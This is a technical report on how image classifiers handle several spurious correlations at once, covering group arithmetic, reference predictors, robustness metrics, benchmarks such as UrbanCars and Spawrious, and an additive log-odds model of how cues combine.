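# Robustness of learned predictors to several simultaneous spurious correlations

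## What it means for several spurious correlations to be present at once

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a label and some part of the input that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. Suppose someone trains an image classifier on photographs to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows stand on pasture and most of the camels on sand, so the colour of the ground predicts the animal nearly as well as its shape does. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) uses this textbook case to describe the usual failure, in which the classifier tends to label a cow as a camel when the cow stands against a yellow background. A predictor is robust to spurious correlations if it stays accurate when such links no longer hold.

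For years researchers mostly studied one spurious correlation at a time. Waterbirds, the most widely used test set, pairs waterbirds with water and landbirds with land, so the background is the only cue it can test. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) called the assumption of a single spurious correlation "tenuous" in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. A photograph's background, other objects, camera angle, sharpness and any watermark can each correlate with the label. They also found that reducing a model's reliance on one cue can increase its errors due to another, so success against one cue is weak evidence of success against several.

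### The parts of the problem

The core feature is the part of the input that determines the label and stays reliable when conditions change. When the task is to label photographs as cat or dog, the core feature is the animal. A spurious cue, or cue, is a part of the input that correlates with the label in the training data but need not do so in use. If most of the dog pictures have a blue border and most of the cat pictures have a red one, the border is a cue. The letter k stands for the number of cues.

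The correlation strength of a cue is the share of training examples in which the cue agrees with the label. A strength of 0.95 means that 95 dogs in 100 have the blue border and 5 have the red one. For a cue with two values and two equally common labels, 0.5 means no correlation.

A group is the set of all examples that share one combination of label and cue values, such as red-bordered dogs. With k two-valued cues and a two-valued label there are 2^(k+1) groups, so one cue gives 4, two give 8 and four give 32. Often it matters only which cues disagree with the label, not what the label is. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) therefore uses flip groups. The flip group for a set of cues contains the examples in which those cues disagree with the label, the remaining cues agree, and the core feature is intact. There are 2^k flip groups, including the one in which no cue disagrees. Worst-group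 accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any group.

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It adjusts the model until the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, is as low as it can get on the training data. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, write that average group by group, which in words is:

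average loss = sum over all groups of (share of the group in the data) × (average loss within the group)

The formula treats the animal and the border the same way, so training favors one over the other only to the extent that it lowers the loss more. The formula also gives a group that makes up 0.25% of the data 0.25% of the influence on the result.

### Three words that authors use differently

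In statistics, a correlation is spurious when it is not causal but comes from chance or from a third variable that drives both of the others. This definition doesn't quite match the concern in machine learning. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase governs both the tides and the brightness of the night. The correlation between tides and night light is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is stable and useful for prediction. In a review of 65 machine-learning papers, they found very few that relied on a causal definition. The other criteria were whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would carry over to new data, whether a human would use it, and whether using it would do harm. For robustness, the most important criterion is whether the correlation carries over to new data, so from here on "spurious" describes a correlation that may not.

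Ye and colleagues also require that the cue occur with more than one label. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, reject conditions of this sort because a correlation can be perfect in the data and still be spurious. They are right, and the perfect case is the worst one, because the training data then contain no counterexample.

"Shortcut" can refer to a cue in the data or to a model's reliance on that cue. Steinmann and colleagues use the word only when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, whereas Li and colleagues and Alavi also apply it to the cue. The distinction matters when there are several cues, since a dataset may contain five and a model trained on it may rely on only two.

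The most confusing term is "confounder". Strictly, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them correlated. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) includes a diagram of a confounder acting on both the diagnosis and a second attribute, but then calls the second attribute, such as the patient's sex, the confounder. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) likewise applies the word to the attribute "male" in a task about hair colour. Steinmann and colleagues recommend keeping "confounder" for the common cause. This report does so, and calls the attribute in the image a "cue".

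### Three kinds of cue

Spatial cues include an object's background, position and orientation. Background is the standard example, as with the cows. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) introduced Biased MNIST, a test set in which position is a cue. Each image is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell, and each digit usually appears in a particular cell, so a model can predict the digit from its location alone. The same images contain six other cues, including the colours and the distracting shapes in the other cells. Orientation would be a cue if, say, most of the trucks in a collection faced left and most of the vans faced right. An engineer can vary a spatial cue but cannot remove it, because an object always has some surroundings and some position.

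Added marks are things that somebody put on the image or into the scene. ImageNet is a large collection of web photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Many training pictures in its carton class carry a watermark in Chinese characters with the names of carton factories or their contact persons. Li and colleagues overlaid a similar watermark, with different wording, on all of ImageNet's validation images, and the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The presence of the watermark seems to matter rather than its text.

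Hospitals also add marks to images. Bell and Wang describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which a network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had picked up on the metal token that technicians place on the patient. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position was part of what made it informative. Skin-cancer photographs may contain the widest range of naturally occurring shortcuts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists surgical markings, band-aids, rulers and camera reflections in a single dataset, all known to act as shortcuts.

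Some cues in a dataset can last longer than others. Steinmann and colleagues separate correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds spend their time near water) from those that come from how people gathered the data, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. New photographs from another source would probably still show waterbirds near water but lack the signature, so two cues that agreed throughout training would no longer agree.

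Noise becomes a cue when its type or amount varies with the class. It is the least obvious kind of cue, because people tend to think of noise as the absence of information. *Learning from Failure* (2020) describes a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which every class but one has its own characteristic corruption, such as Gaussian noise, speckle noise or motion blur, and the remaining class stays clean. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which each of four corruptions was applied to two classes. The model often classified test images with a given corruption as one of the two classes that had it in training, whatever the images showed.

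Müller and Berens built a medical version using retinal scans, in which the task was to detect drusen (deposits under the retina). They imitated acquisition noise by filtering out a narrow band of spatial frequencies. In training, the filter's presence matched the diagnosis in 95% of scans. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random diseased scan above a random healthy one, where 50% is guessing. The standard model reached 99% on test scans without the filter, 92% when half the scans had it regardless of diagnosis, and 74% when the training pattern was reversed, though the last figure varied widely between training runs.

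A noise cue also damages the core feature. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) points out that blurring, pixelation and JPEG compression permanently destroy parts of the image. Cropping a border off a picture of a cat leaves the whole cat, but nothing can fully restore a blurred one, so the core feature is weaker in the images where the cue is strongest.

### Noise that has nothing to do with the label

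Noise added to images regardless of their class makes them harder to classify, but it is not a spurious correlation. *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) describes a test that added Gaussian noise in this way to 10% of ImageNet's training images and half of its validation images. Accuracy was 51.1% on the whole validation set and 45.5% on the noisy half. The paper does not treat the noise as a spurious correlation either.

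Noise is a cue if the share of noisy images differs between classes. If the share is the same in every class, the noise carries no information about the label and only hides the core feature. Label-independent noise lowers accuracy on an ordinary test set, so the problem is easy to notice. Label-dependent noise can *raise* accuracy there because the test images contain the same pattern, and the harm shows up only when that pattern changes.

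"Noise" can also mean sampling noise, the random variation of a finite sample, which Ye and colleagues mention as a source of spurious correlations. In a small enough dataset, some irrelevant feature will correlate with the label by chance.

### Counting the rare combinations

Much of what makes several cues harder than one is plain arithmetic. Li and colleagues built a dataset of car images, UrbanCars, with two cues of strength 0.95, and assumed that the cues are independent given the label. That means that among images with the same label, one cue's failure says nothing about the other's, and the shares multiply:

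- both cues agree with the label: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%
- only the first disagrees: 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%
- only the second disagrees: 4.75%
- both disagree: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%

At these rates, a set of 8,000 images has 7,220 in which both cues predict the correct label, 380 in which only the first cue is wrong, 380 in which only the second is wrong, and 20 in which both are wrong. Those 20 are few, but a training method can still make some use of them.

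Alavi tested the case with two more cues of the same strength, using 4,000 cats and 4,000 dogs. The four artificial cues were a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. The expected counts are as follows.

| Cues that disagree with the label | Flip groups | Share of images | Expected number in 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 81.45% | 6,516 |
| One | 4 | 17.15% | 1,372 |
| Two | 6 | 1.35% | 108 |
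| Three | 4 | 0.0475% | 3.8 |
| All four | 1 | 0.000625% | 0.05 |

The chance that such a dataset contains an image in which all four cues disagree with the label is about 5%. The dataset would need 3.2 million images for the expected number to be twenty, as in the two-cue case. A method that gives rare groups more weight has no images of this kind to apply it to, and an ordinary test set drawn from the same source will not contain them either. UrbanCars therefore has validation and test sets in which each cue agrees with the label only half the time.

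A second effect works in the same direction, because several cues together leave fewer errors for training to correct. A model that ignored the animal and followed a single cue would be right 95% of the time, and its errors on the other 5% would push training somewhat towards a better rule. A model that followed the majority of four cues and guessed at random on ties would be right 99.3% of the time, whereas one that used only the animal would be right roughly 73% of the time. Alavi's conventionally trained network scored 99.2% on fresh images from the training distribution and 0% on its worst flip group, about what one would expect from a network that had mostly learned to count cues.

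Spurious cues can differ in strength. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) introduced Multi-Color MNIST, in which the left and right halves of the background each have a colour correlated with the digit. In the version used in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (2023), the left colour matches the digit in 99% of images and the right colour in 95%. If the two colours are independent given the digit, both conflict with it in 0.05% of images, or 30 in 60,000.

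When cues have more than two values, the number of groups can become very large. Biased MNIST has ten digits and seven cues with ten values each, which makes 100 million possible groups but only 128 flip groups.

### When the cues go together

Assuming that cues are independent given the label is convenient for whoever designs the experiment. Such cues are still correlated overall because they both follow the label, so two cues of strength 0.95 point to the same class in 90.5% of images. Real cues are often also related in ways the label does not explain. *Partition-and-Debias* (Li, Vo and Nakayama, 2023) found that the young/old label in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is correlated with gender, attractiveness and wearing lipstick. Lipstick and gender are also related to each other, and images with several of these cues at once dominate the data. *BiasEdit* (2026) uses a rebuilt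 CelebA in which smiling faces are mostly both female and young.

A single confounder, in the strict sense, can produce several spurious correlations at once. For example, a hospital might treat more pneumonia than its neighbours, mark its X-rays with its own metal tokens, and use an older machine that produces grainier images. The token and the grain both predict pneumonia, and they tend to appear together because both come from the same hospital.

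The number of images in which two cues both disagree with the label depends heavily on the correlation r between their failures, which is 0 when they fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. If each cue has strength 0.95, both disagree with the label in a fraction 0.0025 + 0.0475r of images. Out of 8,000 images, that is 20 at r = 0, 210 at r = 0.5, and 400 at r = 1.

Images in which both cues fail help train a model to distrust both. As these images become more common, those in which only one cue fails become rarer at the same rate, falling from 380 for each cue at r = 0 to 190 at r = 0.5 and none at r = 1. At r = 1, no amount of data from the same source can show which of the two cues a model relies on, so finding out requires editing the images or using a source in which one cue sometimes fails without the other. If instead the two cues never fail on the same image, each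 is wrong alone in 5% of cases, and collecting more images never produces one in which both are wrong.

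## How the distance from an unconfounded ideal is measured

If the groups in a test set differ only in their cues, a model that ignores every cue will be about equally accurate on every group. A standard model won't be, and measuring how far it falls short requires something to compare it with. At least three predictors fit the description of an unconfounded ideal, and their accuracies can be far apart, though authors often write as if there were only one.

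### Three reference predictors

The core-only predictor is the best possible predictor that uses only the core feature. It is a theoretical limit, and nobody knows its exact accuracy except on artificial data.

An engineer can train the balanced-data model in practice, using the same architecture as the model under test and training data that contain every combination of label and cues equally often. Its accuracy also depends on the number of training images, which matters a great deal when the data are balanced by discarding images. In UrbanCars, the car dataset with two cues, each of the two rarest groups makes up 0.125% of the training set, so cutting all eight groups to that size leaves 1% of the images. When Li and colleagues trained a model on such a subset, its accuracy fell by only 6.3 points when both cues were wrong, but it was just 71.1% on data like the full training set. The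 model mostly did not use the cues, and it probably had too few images to learn much about cars.

Another way to balance the data is to show the rare images more often during training. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023) did this on Waterbirds in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*. Worst-group accuracy was about 88% when the network started from weights learned on ImageNet and about 51%, no better than chance, when it started from random weights. They attribute the low accuracy to the small dataset and the difficulty of telling the birds apart. A balanced-data model is therefore a fair reference only if it starts from the same weights as the model under test.

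The randomised-cue model trains on the original images with every cue replaced at random. It trains on as many cars as the standard model, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the correlations. Building it requires editing every cue, which is easy when the cue is the background behind a car but hard when it is the sex of a face in a photograph, because everything else has to stay the same. On UrbanCars, the closest available substitute is Li and colleagues' own method, Last Layer Ensemble, which swaps backgrounds and objects between the two classes. The match is inexact because the method also trains several output layers and combines them. Its accuracy was 90.8% on images where both cues indicated the wrong class, so the car alone must support roughly 90% accuracy.

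With unlimited data and a network that learns everything there is to learn, all three references would agree unless a cue damages the core feature. Suppose the cue is blur, and we randomise it by blurring half the images in each class. The resulting model no longer associates blur with a label, but it still can't recognise a blurred cat as well as a sharp one. Its accuracy is lower than that of a core-only predictor working on sharp images, but spurious correlation doesn't cause the difference.

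### Why the ideal can score below a standard model

On data like the training set, the cues are informative, so a predictor that ignores them is less accurate. If the core feature predicts the label correctly 90% of the time and a cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, following the cue is more accurate than using only the core feature. The difference can be larger with more cues, as in Alavi's four-cue experiment with cats and dogs.

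Trained models show the same trade-off. In SpuCoMNIST, a digit dataset built by Joshi and colleagues, the background colour agrees with the class in 99.5% of images. In the version with the largest patches of colour, ERM reached 99.5% accuracy on average and 0% on its worst group, while training on balanced batches reached 97.3% on average and 76.8% on the worst group. On UrbanCars, a method that uses a separate classifier for each combination of cue values scored 89.0% in distribution, compared with 97.6% for ERM, but its accuracy stayed within about two points of 89.0% whichever cues disagreed.

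A drop in accuracy on familiar data is therefore not in itself a sign of either a defect or robustness. The model trained on 1% of UrbanCars also lost accuracy there, and for a worse reason. Last Layer Ensemble kept 96.7% accuracy, so ignoring the cues did not require losing all of the 8.6 points that the separate classifiers lost.

### When an unstable cue is worth using

So far the core feature has been fully visible in the input. If part of it is missing, a cue may be the only source of information about the missing part. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give the example of laboratory measurements that stand in for a patient's underlying physiological state. A change in measurement practice can weaken the link between the measurements and that state, but until then a doctor who ignored them would lose useful information.

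Their mathematical example has an outcome Y with two causes, C₁ and C₂, of which only C₂ is visible. A third variable X does not affect Y but carries information about the hidden cause:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise

X = C₁ − C₂ + noise

Each cause and each noise term has variance 1. A predictor that uses only C₂ has a mean squared error of 2, because C₁ and the noise in Y each contribute 1. The sum X + C₂ equals C₁ plus noise, and half of that sum is the best available estimate of C₁. Using this estimate as well reduces the error to 1.5.

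If X picks up extra noise of variance v after training, the error of the predictor that uses X becomes 1.5 + v/4, so leaving X out is better once v exceeds 2. If the mean of the hidden cause shifts by m instead, the error is 2 + m² without X and 1.5 + m²/4 with it, so using X helps more as the shift grows. The best choice therefore depends on what changed.

Zuo and Wang's method chooses which inputs to use separately for each environment. It learns from several training environments a rule for making this choice based on summaries of the unlabelled inputs, such as their variances and correlations. On hourly bike rentals in Washington, with each day as an environment, its mean squared error was 33.78, compared with 35.08 for ordinary least squares on all the weather variables. A method restricted to relationships that hold in every environment found none, so it predicted the average, with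 an error of 47.44. A more flexible predictor that adjusted all its coefficients to the day had the lowest error, 30.37. The gains were very small on census incomes.

The method needs a batch of inputs from the new environment and training environments in which the cue was sometimes unreliable. No such method can handle the case where extra noise in the hidden cause and extra noise in X produce exactly the same distribution of visible inputs. X is worth keeping if the noise is in the hidden cause, but worth dropping if the noise is in X and is large enough. When it is unclear which change to expect, ignoring the cue is the cautious choice. The case for ignoring it is simpler in UrbanCars, because the car is clearly visible and determines the label.

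### The metrics

Besides worst-group accuracy, four quantities do most of the work.

- In-distribution accuracy = sum over all groups of (share of the group in the training data) × (accuracy on the group)
- Gap for one cue = accuracy when only that cue disagrees with the label − in-distribution accuracy
- Joint gap = accuracy when all cues disagree with the label − in-distribution accuracy
- Prediction-change rate for one cue = (number of test images whose predicted label changes when someone swaps that cue) ÷ (number of test images)

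Li and colleagues introduced the gaps for UrbanCars. Their ERM model, a ResNet-50, had an in-distribution accuracy of 97.6%, a background gap of −15.3, a gap of −11.2 for the second object, and a joint gap of −69.2. Adding each gap to the in-distribution accuracy gives the accuracy on the corresponding kind of image. The in-distribution accuracy is a weighted average over all the kinds of image, so it can then be used to calculate the accuracy on images where both cues agree with the label.

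| Images in which | Share of training data | ERM accuracy | Difference from 97.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the label | 90.25% | 99.2% | +1.6 |
| Only the background disagrees | 4.75% | 82.3% | −15.3 |
| Only the object disagrees | 4.75% | 86.4% | −11.2 |
| Both disagree | 0.25% | 28.4% | −69.2 |

There are only two classes, so 28.4% is well below the 50% that guessing would give. On most of these images, the cues influence the prediction more than the car does. The joint gap is also much larger than the 26.5-point sum of the two single gaps, so testing one cue at a time would badly underestimate it.

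None of this has much effect on in-distribution accuracy. Classifying every image in the last row correctly would raise it by less than 0.2 points. If all four kinds of image were equally common, the model's accuracy would be about 74%.

A model can have small gaps because it performs badly everywhere. A classifier that guesses at random, for example, has gaps of zero. Gaps are therefore useful only alongside an accuracy figure.

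The prediction-change rate needs pairs of images that differ in one cue, but it doesn't need labels. It also counts changes that cancel out in the accuracy. If a new background makes 12% of images go from right to wrong and 4% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by 8 points but 16% of the predictions have changed. The change in accuracy on paired images is therefore a lower limit on the prediction-change rate. When Li and colleagues' watermark lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 26.7 points, it must have changed at least 26.7% of the predictions. If UrbanCars paired its images in the same way, the table implies that swapping the background of an image with two agreeing cues would change ERM's prediction at least 17% of the time, and swapping both cues would change it at least 71% of the time.

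A related test compares a network's internal representations. In *BAdd*, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) made ten copies of each test digit with different background colours and measured how similar the network's representations of the copies were, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For a standard network, the average similarity was 0.889 when the colour had matched the digit in 99% of training images and 0.416 when it had matched in 99.9%. This test can detect that a cue affects a network's representations even when its answer stays the same, so it does not replace counting changed answers.

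Some of the change after any swap may come from the editing rather than the cue. A sensible control is to replace the background with another of the same kind, such as one alley with another, and subtract the changes this causes.

### What worst-group accuracy hides

Most work on single cues reports worst-group accuracy, which is reasonable in that setting. With several cues, the worst group is usually the one where they all disagree with the label, and a model's accuracy on the other groups can change a lot without affecting worst-group accuracy.

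Li and colleagues, for example, trained a model on a subset of UrbanCars that they had balanced for the second object but not for the background. The ERM figures below differ slightly from those above because they come from a run that used the same object labels to decide when to stop training.

| | ERM | Balanced for the object only |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 97.6% | 93.1% |
| Only the background disagrees | 82.2% | 32.9% |
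| Only the object disagrees | 86.6% | 95.6% |
| Both disagree | 28.8% | 30.7% |

The balanced model has become far more dependent on the background, and its accuracy when only the background disagrees has fallen by 49 points. This is the Whac-A-Mole effect. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest figure in each column, is still about two points higher for the balanced model, so using it alone would make the change look like a small improvement.

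The gaps also leave out differences between urban and country cars, because each of these rows averages over both. If the model does worse on one type, the true worst group's accuracy is below the lowest number in the column. Reporting all eight accuracies would solve this for UrbanCars, but the number of groups grows quickly as cues are added, and the rarest groups may have too few test images for a reliable estimate. The lowest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too low.

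The choice of metric can affect training as well. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues stopped training each model when worst-group accuracy on the validation set was highest. The standard ERM result therefore depends on labels for both cues, which an engineer unaware of the cues would not have. Using these labels seems to have made little difference here, since ERM's joint gap was between −68.5 and −69.2 whether they chose the stopping point with labels for the background, the object or both.

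### How the test sets are built

To make UrbanCars, Li and colleagues cut out cars from one image collection, pasted each in the centre of a background from another, and added an object from a third on the right. Urban cars are types such as sedans and hatchbacks, and country cars are types such as trucks and vans. The urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and the urban objects include fireplugs and stop signs. Country cars mostly appear on forest or field roads next to animals such as cows and horses. Because the designers control both the background and the object, they can measure every gap. However, the collages are less natural than photographs, and two independent cues of equal strength are a special case.

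ImageNet-W is Li and colleagues' set of ImageNet validation images with a transparent watermark added across the centre of each. The watermark imitates a cue that arose naturally in the training data. ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of the original validation images of cartons, none of which carries the watermark. Adding it raises that figure by 40 points but lowers overall accuracy, so Li and colleagues report the rise for cartons as a separate metric.

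To cover other cues in ImageNet, they combined it with existing test sets that change the texture or the background. The background test compares images that have a background from their own class with images that have one from a random class. Each set changes only its own cue, so there is no joint gap. The drops are also hard to compare across cues. ERM lost 69 points on images redrawn in the texture of paintings and 5 points on the background test, but repainting a whole image probably also makes the object itself harder to recognise.

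*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, and a captioning model to discard pictures without a visible dog. In the many-to-many splits, each pair of breeds appears with a pair of backgrounds. In the hard version, all the training pictures of bulldogs and dachshunds show a beach or snow, and all those of labradors and corgis show mountains or desert. The test set swaps the backgrounds between the pairs. A model can use the background to narrow the answer to two breeds and the dog's appearance to choose between them, but at test time the background indicates the wrong pair. ERM with a ResNet-18 scored 47.0% on this split, where guessing gives 25%. These splits have several backgrounds but only one kind of spurious cue, so they can't be used to test whether reducing reliance on one cue increases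 reliance on another.

In FB-Biased-MNIST, by Sarridis and colleagues, the background colour and the colour of the handwritten digit each match the digit's identity in 90%, 95% or 99% of training images. A standard network scored 82.5%, 57.9% and 25.5% on the three versions. The same network scored 90.8% when the background was the only cue, at 99% strength. In the test set, each colour matches the digit 10% of the time, which is chance. If the colours are independent, both disagree with the digit in 81% of test images, so overall accuracy mostly reflects accuracy on images where both cues are wrong. Two wrong cues usually point to different digits here, whereas in UrbanCars, which has only two classes, they always point to the same wrong answer.

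SpuCo is a software package by Joshi and colleagues with two datasets. SpuCoMNIST has one cue, the background colour. Users can change the size and variability of the coloured patch and the amount of noise in the labels and digits. SpuCoAnimals consists of ImageNet photographs sorted by background using CLIP, an image-and-text model. Landbirds are correlated with land backgrounds, waterbirds with water, small dogs with indoor scenes and big dogs with outdoor scenes. A network trained from scratch recognised 89.9% of small dogs indoors and 8.3% of those outdoors. The dataset contains two spurious correlations, but each class has only one of them, so two cues never fail on the same image. Joshi and colleagues mistakenly write that UrbanCars contains only one spurious feature.

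| Test set | Cues | Agreement with the label in training | Can both cues fail on one image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | Background, second object | 95% each | Yes |
| ImageNet-W and companion sets | Watermark, texture, background | Not controlled | Not tested |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | Background | 100% between pairs | No, one cue |
| FB-Biased-MNIST | Background colour, digit colour | 90%, 95% or 99% each | Yes |
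| SpuCoMNIST | Background colour | 99.5% | No, one cue |
| SpuCoAnimals | Land or water, indoors or outdoors | About 95% | No, one cue per class |

### Do different test sets favour the same methods?

A method that does well on one test set may do badly on another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods and found that the results on some benchmarks were only weakly correlated. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of objects in varied contexts, were negatively correlated, and the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied by similar amounts on both, so the negative correlation wasn't due to one benchmark having become too easy to separate the methods.

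They propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- ERM failure: standard training produces clearly different accuracies on different groups.
- Discriminative power: different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- Convergent validity: the benchmark ranks methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

The last criterion needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use a statistic, K, that compares ERM with a model whose training gives rare groups more weight:

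K = log [ (probability of the worst group's true labels under the reweighted model) ÷ (probability of the same labels under ERM) ]

A high K means that the spurious correlation accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but about zero for ImageNetBG, a background benchmark that met none of the three criteria. MultiNLI, a language benchmark, met the first two criteria but not the third, convergent validity.

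They suggest that engineers compute K for their own data and use the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets. On those five, it beat the method with the best average over all benchmarks by only 0.2 to 2.2 points, and on another dataset it lost by 3.6 points. It is a sensible rule of thumb, but not a strong one. It is also less suited to several cues. K depends only on the worst group, so two datasets could have the same K while their models rely on quite different cues.

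Bell and colleagues did not assess UrbanCars, ImageNet-W, Spawrious, FB-Biased-MNIST or either of the SpuCo datasets. UrbanCars would easily meet the first two criteria, because ERM's accuracy ranges from 28% to 99% across kinds of image and the methods Li and colleagues tested have joint gaps from −86.5 to +0.4. The ImageNet background test looks weaker, because all the ResNet-50 results lie between −6.4 and −3.8. Convergent validity is harder to judge. Sarridis and colleagues report results on both UrbanCars and FB-Biased-MNIST, but only their own method appears in both tables.

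## How several cues combine in one decision

On UrbanCars, when both cues disagreed with the label, the standard model lost far more accuracy than the sum of its losses when only one cue disagreed. A short probability calculation accounts for most of this pattern. It also shows why a model that stops using one cue can become less accurate on images where a different cue is wrong.

### The additive rule

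Suppose that there are two equally common labels, A and B, and that each feature of an image, whether core or cue, points to one of them. A feature's reliability, r, is the share of training images in which it points to the correct label, so a cue's reliability is its correlation strength. Suppose also that the features are independent given the label. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of A against B as a product with one factor for each feature: r/(1 − r) if the feature points to A, and (1 − r)/r if it points to B. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

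log-odds of A = (sum of log(r/(1 − r)) over the features that point to A) − (sum of log(r/(1 − r)) over the features that point to B)

Each feature adds or subtracts its salience, log(r/(1 − r)), where r is the feature's reliability. The best possible predictor chooses A if the total is positive and B if it is negative. Salience is 0 at a reliability of 0.5, 1.39 at 0.8, 2.94 at 0.95 and 4.60 at 0.99, so it rises steeply as a feature approaches perfect agreement with the label.

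An image's margin is the total salience of the features that point to its correct label minus the total salience of those that point to the other label. The predictor is right when the margin is positive.

Alavi proves that logistic regression, a model that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, learns exactly these saliences from unlimited data of this kind. Covering a cue means making it uninformative in training, for example by replacing it at random in every image. This sets its reliability to 0.5 and its salience to 0, and leaves the other saliences unchanged. If one label is more common than the other, the sum gains a constant that favours the common label. For instance, when 21% of the training images show waterbirds and the rest show landbirds, every waterbird's margin is 1.3 lower than it would be with equal classes.

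### A worked example

If a core feature has a reliability of 0.9, a strong cue 0.95 and a weak cue 0.8, their saliences are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. Any two of these add up to more than the third, so the best predictor follows the majority of the three features.

The predictor is right 96.7% of the time under training conditions. On balanced data, each cue agrees with the label half the time. Both cues are right in a quarter of the images, and the predictor is always right on these. In half of the images, one cue is right and the other is wrong, so the prediction depends on the core feature and is right 90% of the time. In the last quarter, both cues are wrong and so is the predictor. Its accuracy on balanced data is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%. If both cues always point to the wrong label, its accuracy is 0%.

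| Predictor | Training conditions | Balanced data | Both cues reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three features | 96.7% | 70% | 0% |
| Weak cue covered | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Strong cue covered | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Both cues covered (core alone) | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Covering only the weak cue makes the predictor less accurate, because the strong cue then outweighs the core and alone determines every prediction. Accuracy falls by 20 points on balanced data but would fall by less than two on an ordinary test set. Covering only the strong cue works as well as covering both, because the core outweighs the weak cue.

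The margins show what happens to each flip group. These figures are for images in which the core feature points to the correct label.

| Cues that disagree with the label | Nothing covered | Weak cue covered | Strong cue covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Weak only | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| Strong only | 0.6 | −0.7 | 3.6 |
| Both | −2.1 | −0.7 | 0.8 |

### Why two wrong cues cost more than the sum of the parts

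The cues' log-odds add up, but accuracy depends only on whether the total is above zero, so two wrong cues can reduce accuracy by much more than the sum of their separate effects. In the example, the full predictor is right on 100% of images when both cues agree with the label, 90% when only one disagrees, and 0% when both do. One wrong cue removes most of the margin but usually leaves the total above zero, and a second pushes it below.

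Real images vary in how clearly they show the core feature, so the margins in a group are spread around an average and accuracy changes gradually. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve of fixed width, and each wrong cue shifts the curve down by a fixed amount. The ERM figures for UrbanCars can be used to check this. The 99.2% accuracy on images where both cues agree places the centre of the curve 2.41 standard deviations above zero. By the same reasoning, a wrong background lowers the centre by 1.48 and a wrong object by 1.31. Both together would put it 0.38 below zero, which corresponds to an accuracy of 35%. Li and colleagues measured 28.4%. Adding the effects on the margin is therefore somewhat too optimistic, but it gets much closer than subtracting the two single losses from 99.2%, which would have given 69.5%.

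Alavi ran a more direct test on the four-cue network for cats and dogs. For each test image, Alavi measured how much the log-odds moved when each cue alone was wrong, added up these effects, and used the sums to predict the accuracy of every group with two or more wrong cues. Across 880 combinations of model and group, the predictions were off by 1.0 point on average and by 16 points at most. Using one average effect per cue instead of per-image effects raised the average error to 2.9 points and the largest to 69.8. The effects of cues on an image add up, but using an average effect per cue can give a badly wrong accuracy for a particular group.

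### What covering a cue does to each group

In the example, covering the weak cue made the predictor wrong on the group in which only the strong cue disagrees with the label. The weak cue agreed with the label there and contributed 1.39 to a margin of only 0.64. Alavi's general condition is that covering a cue changes a group's predictions from right to wrong exactly when the cue agrees with the label in that group and the group's margin is positive but no larger than the cue's salience.

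The additive model can explain the Whac-A-Mole effect, though slightly differently from the usual description, in which mitigating one cue amplifies reliance on another. In the additive model, the remaining cue keeps the same weight but does more damage because the mitigated cue no longer offsets it.

Covering a cue can't lower the worst group's margin in this way. In that group every uncovered cue disagrees with the label, so the margin is the salience of the core minus the saliences of all the uncovered cues. Covering one of these cues removes its salience from the subtraction and raises the margin. Other groups may lose support, but none can fall below the new worst margin, which is higher than the old one. In the example, covering the weak cue raises the worst margin from −2.1 to −0.7. Both margins are negative, so worst-group accuracy stays at 0% despite the improvement.

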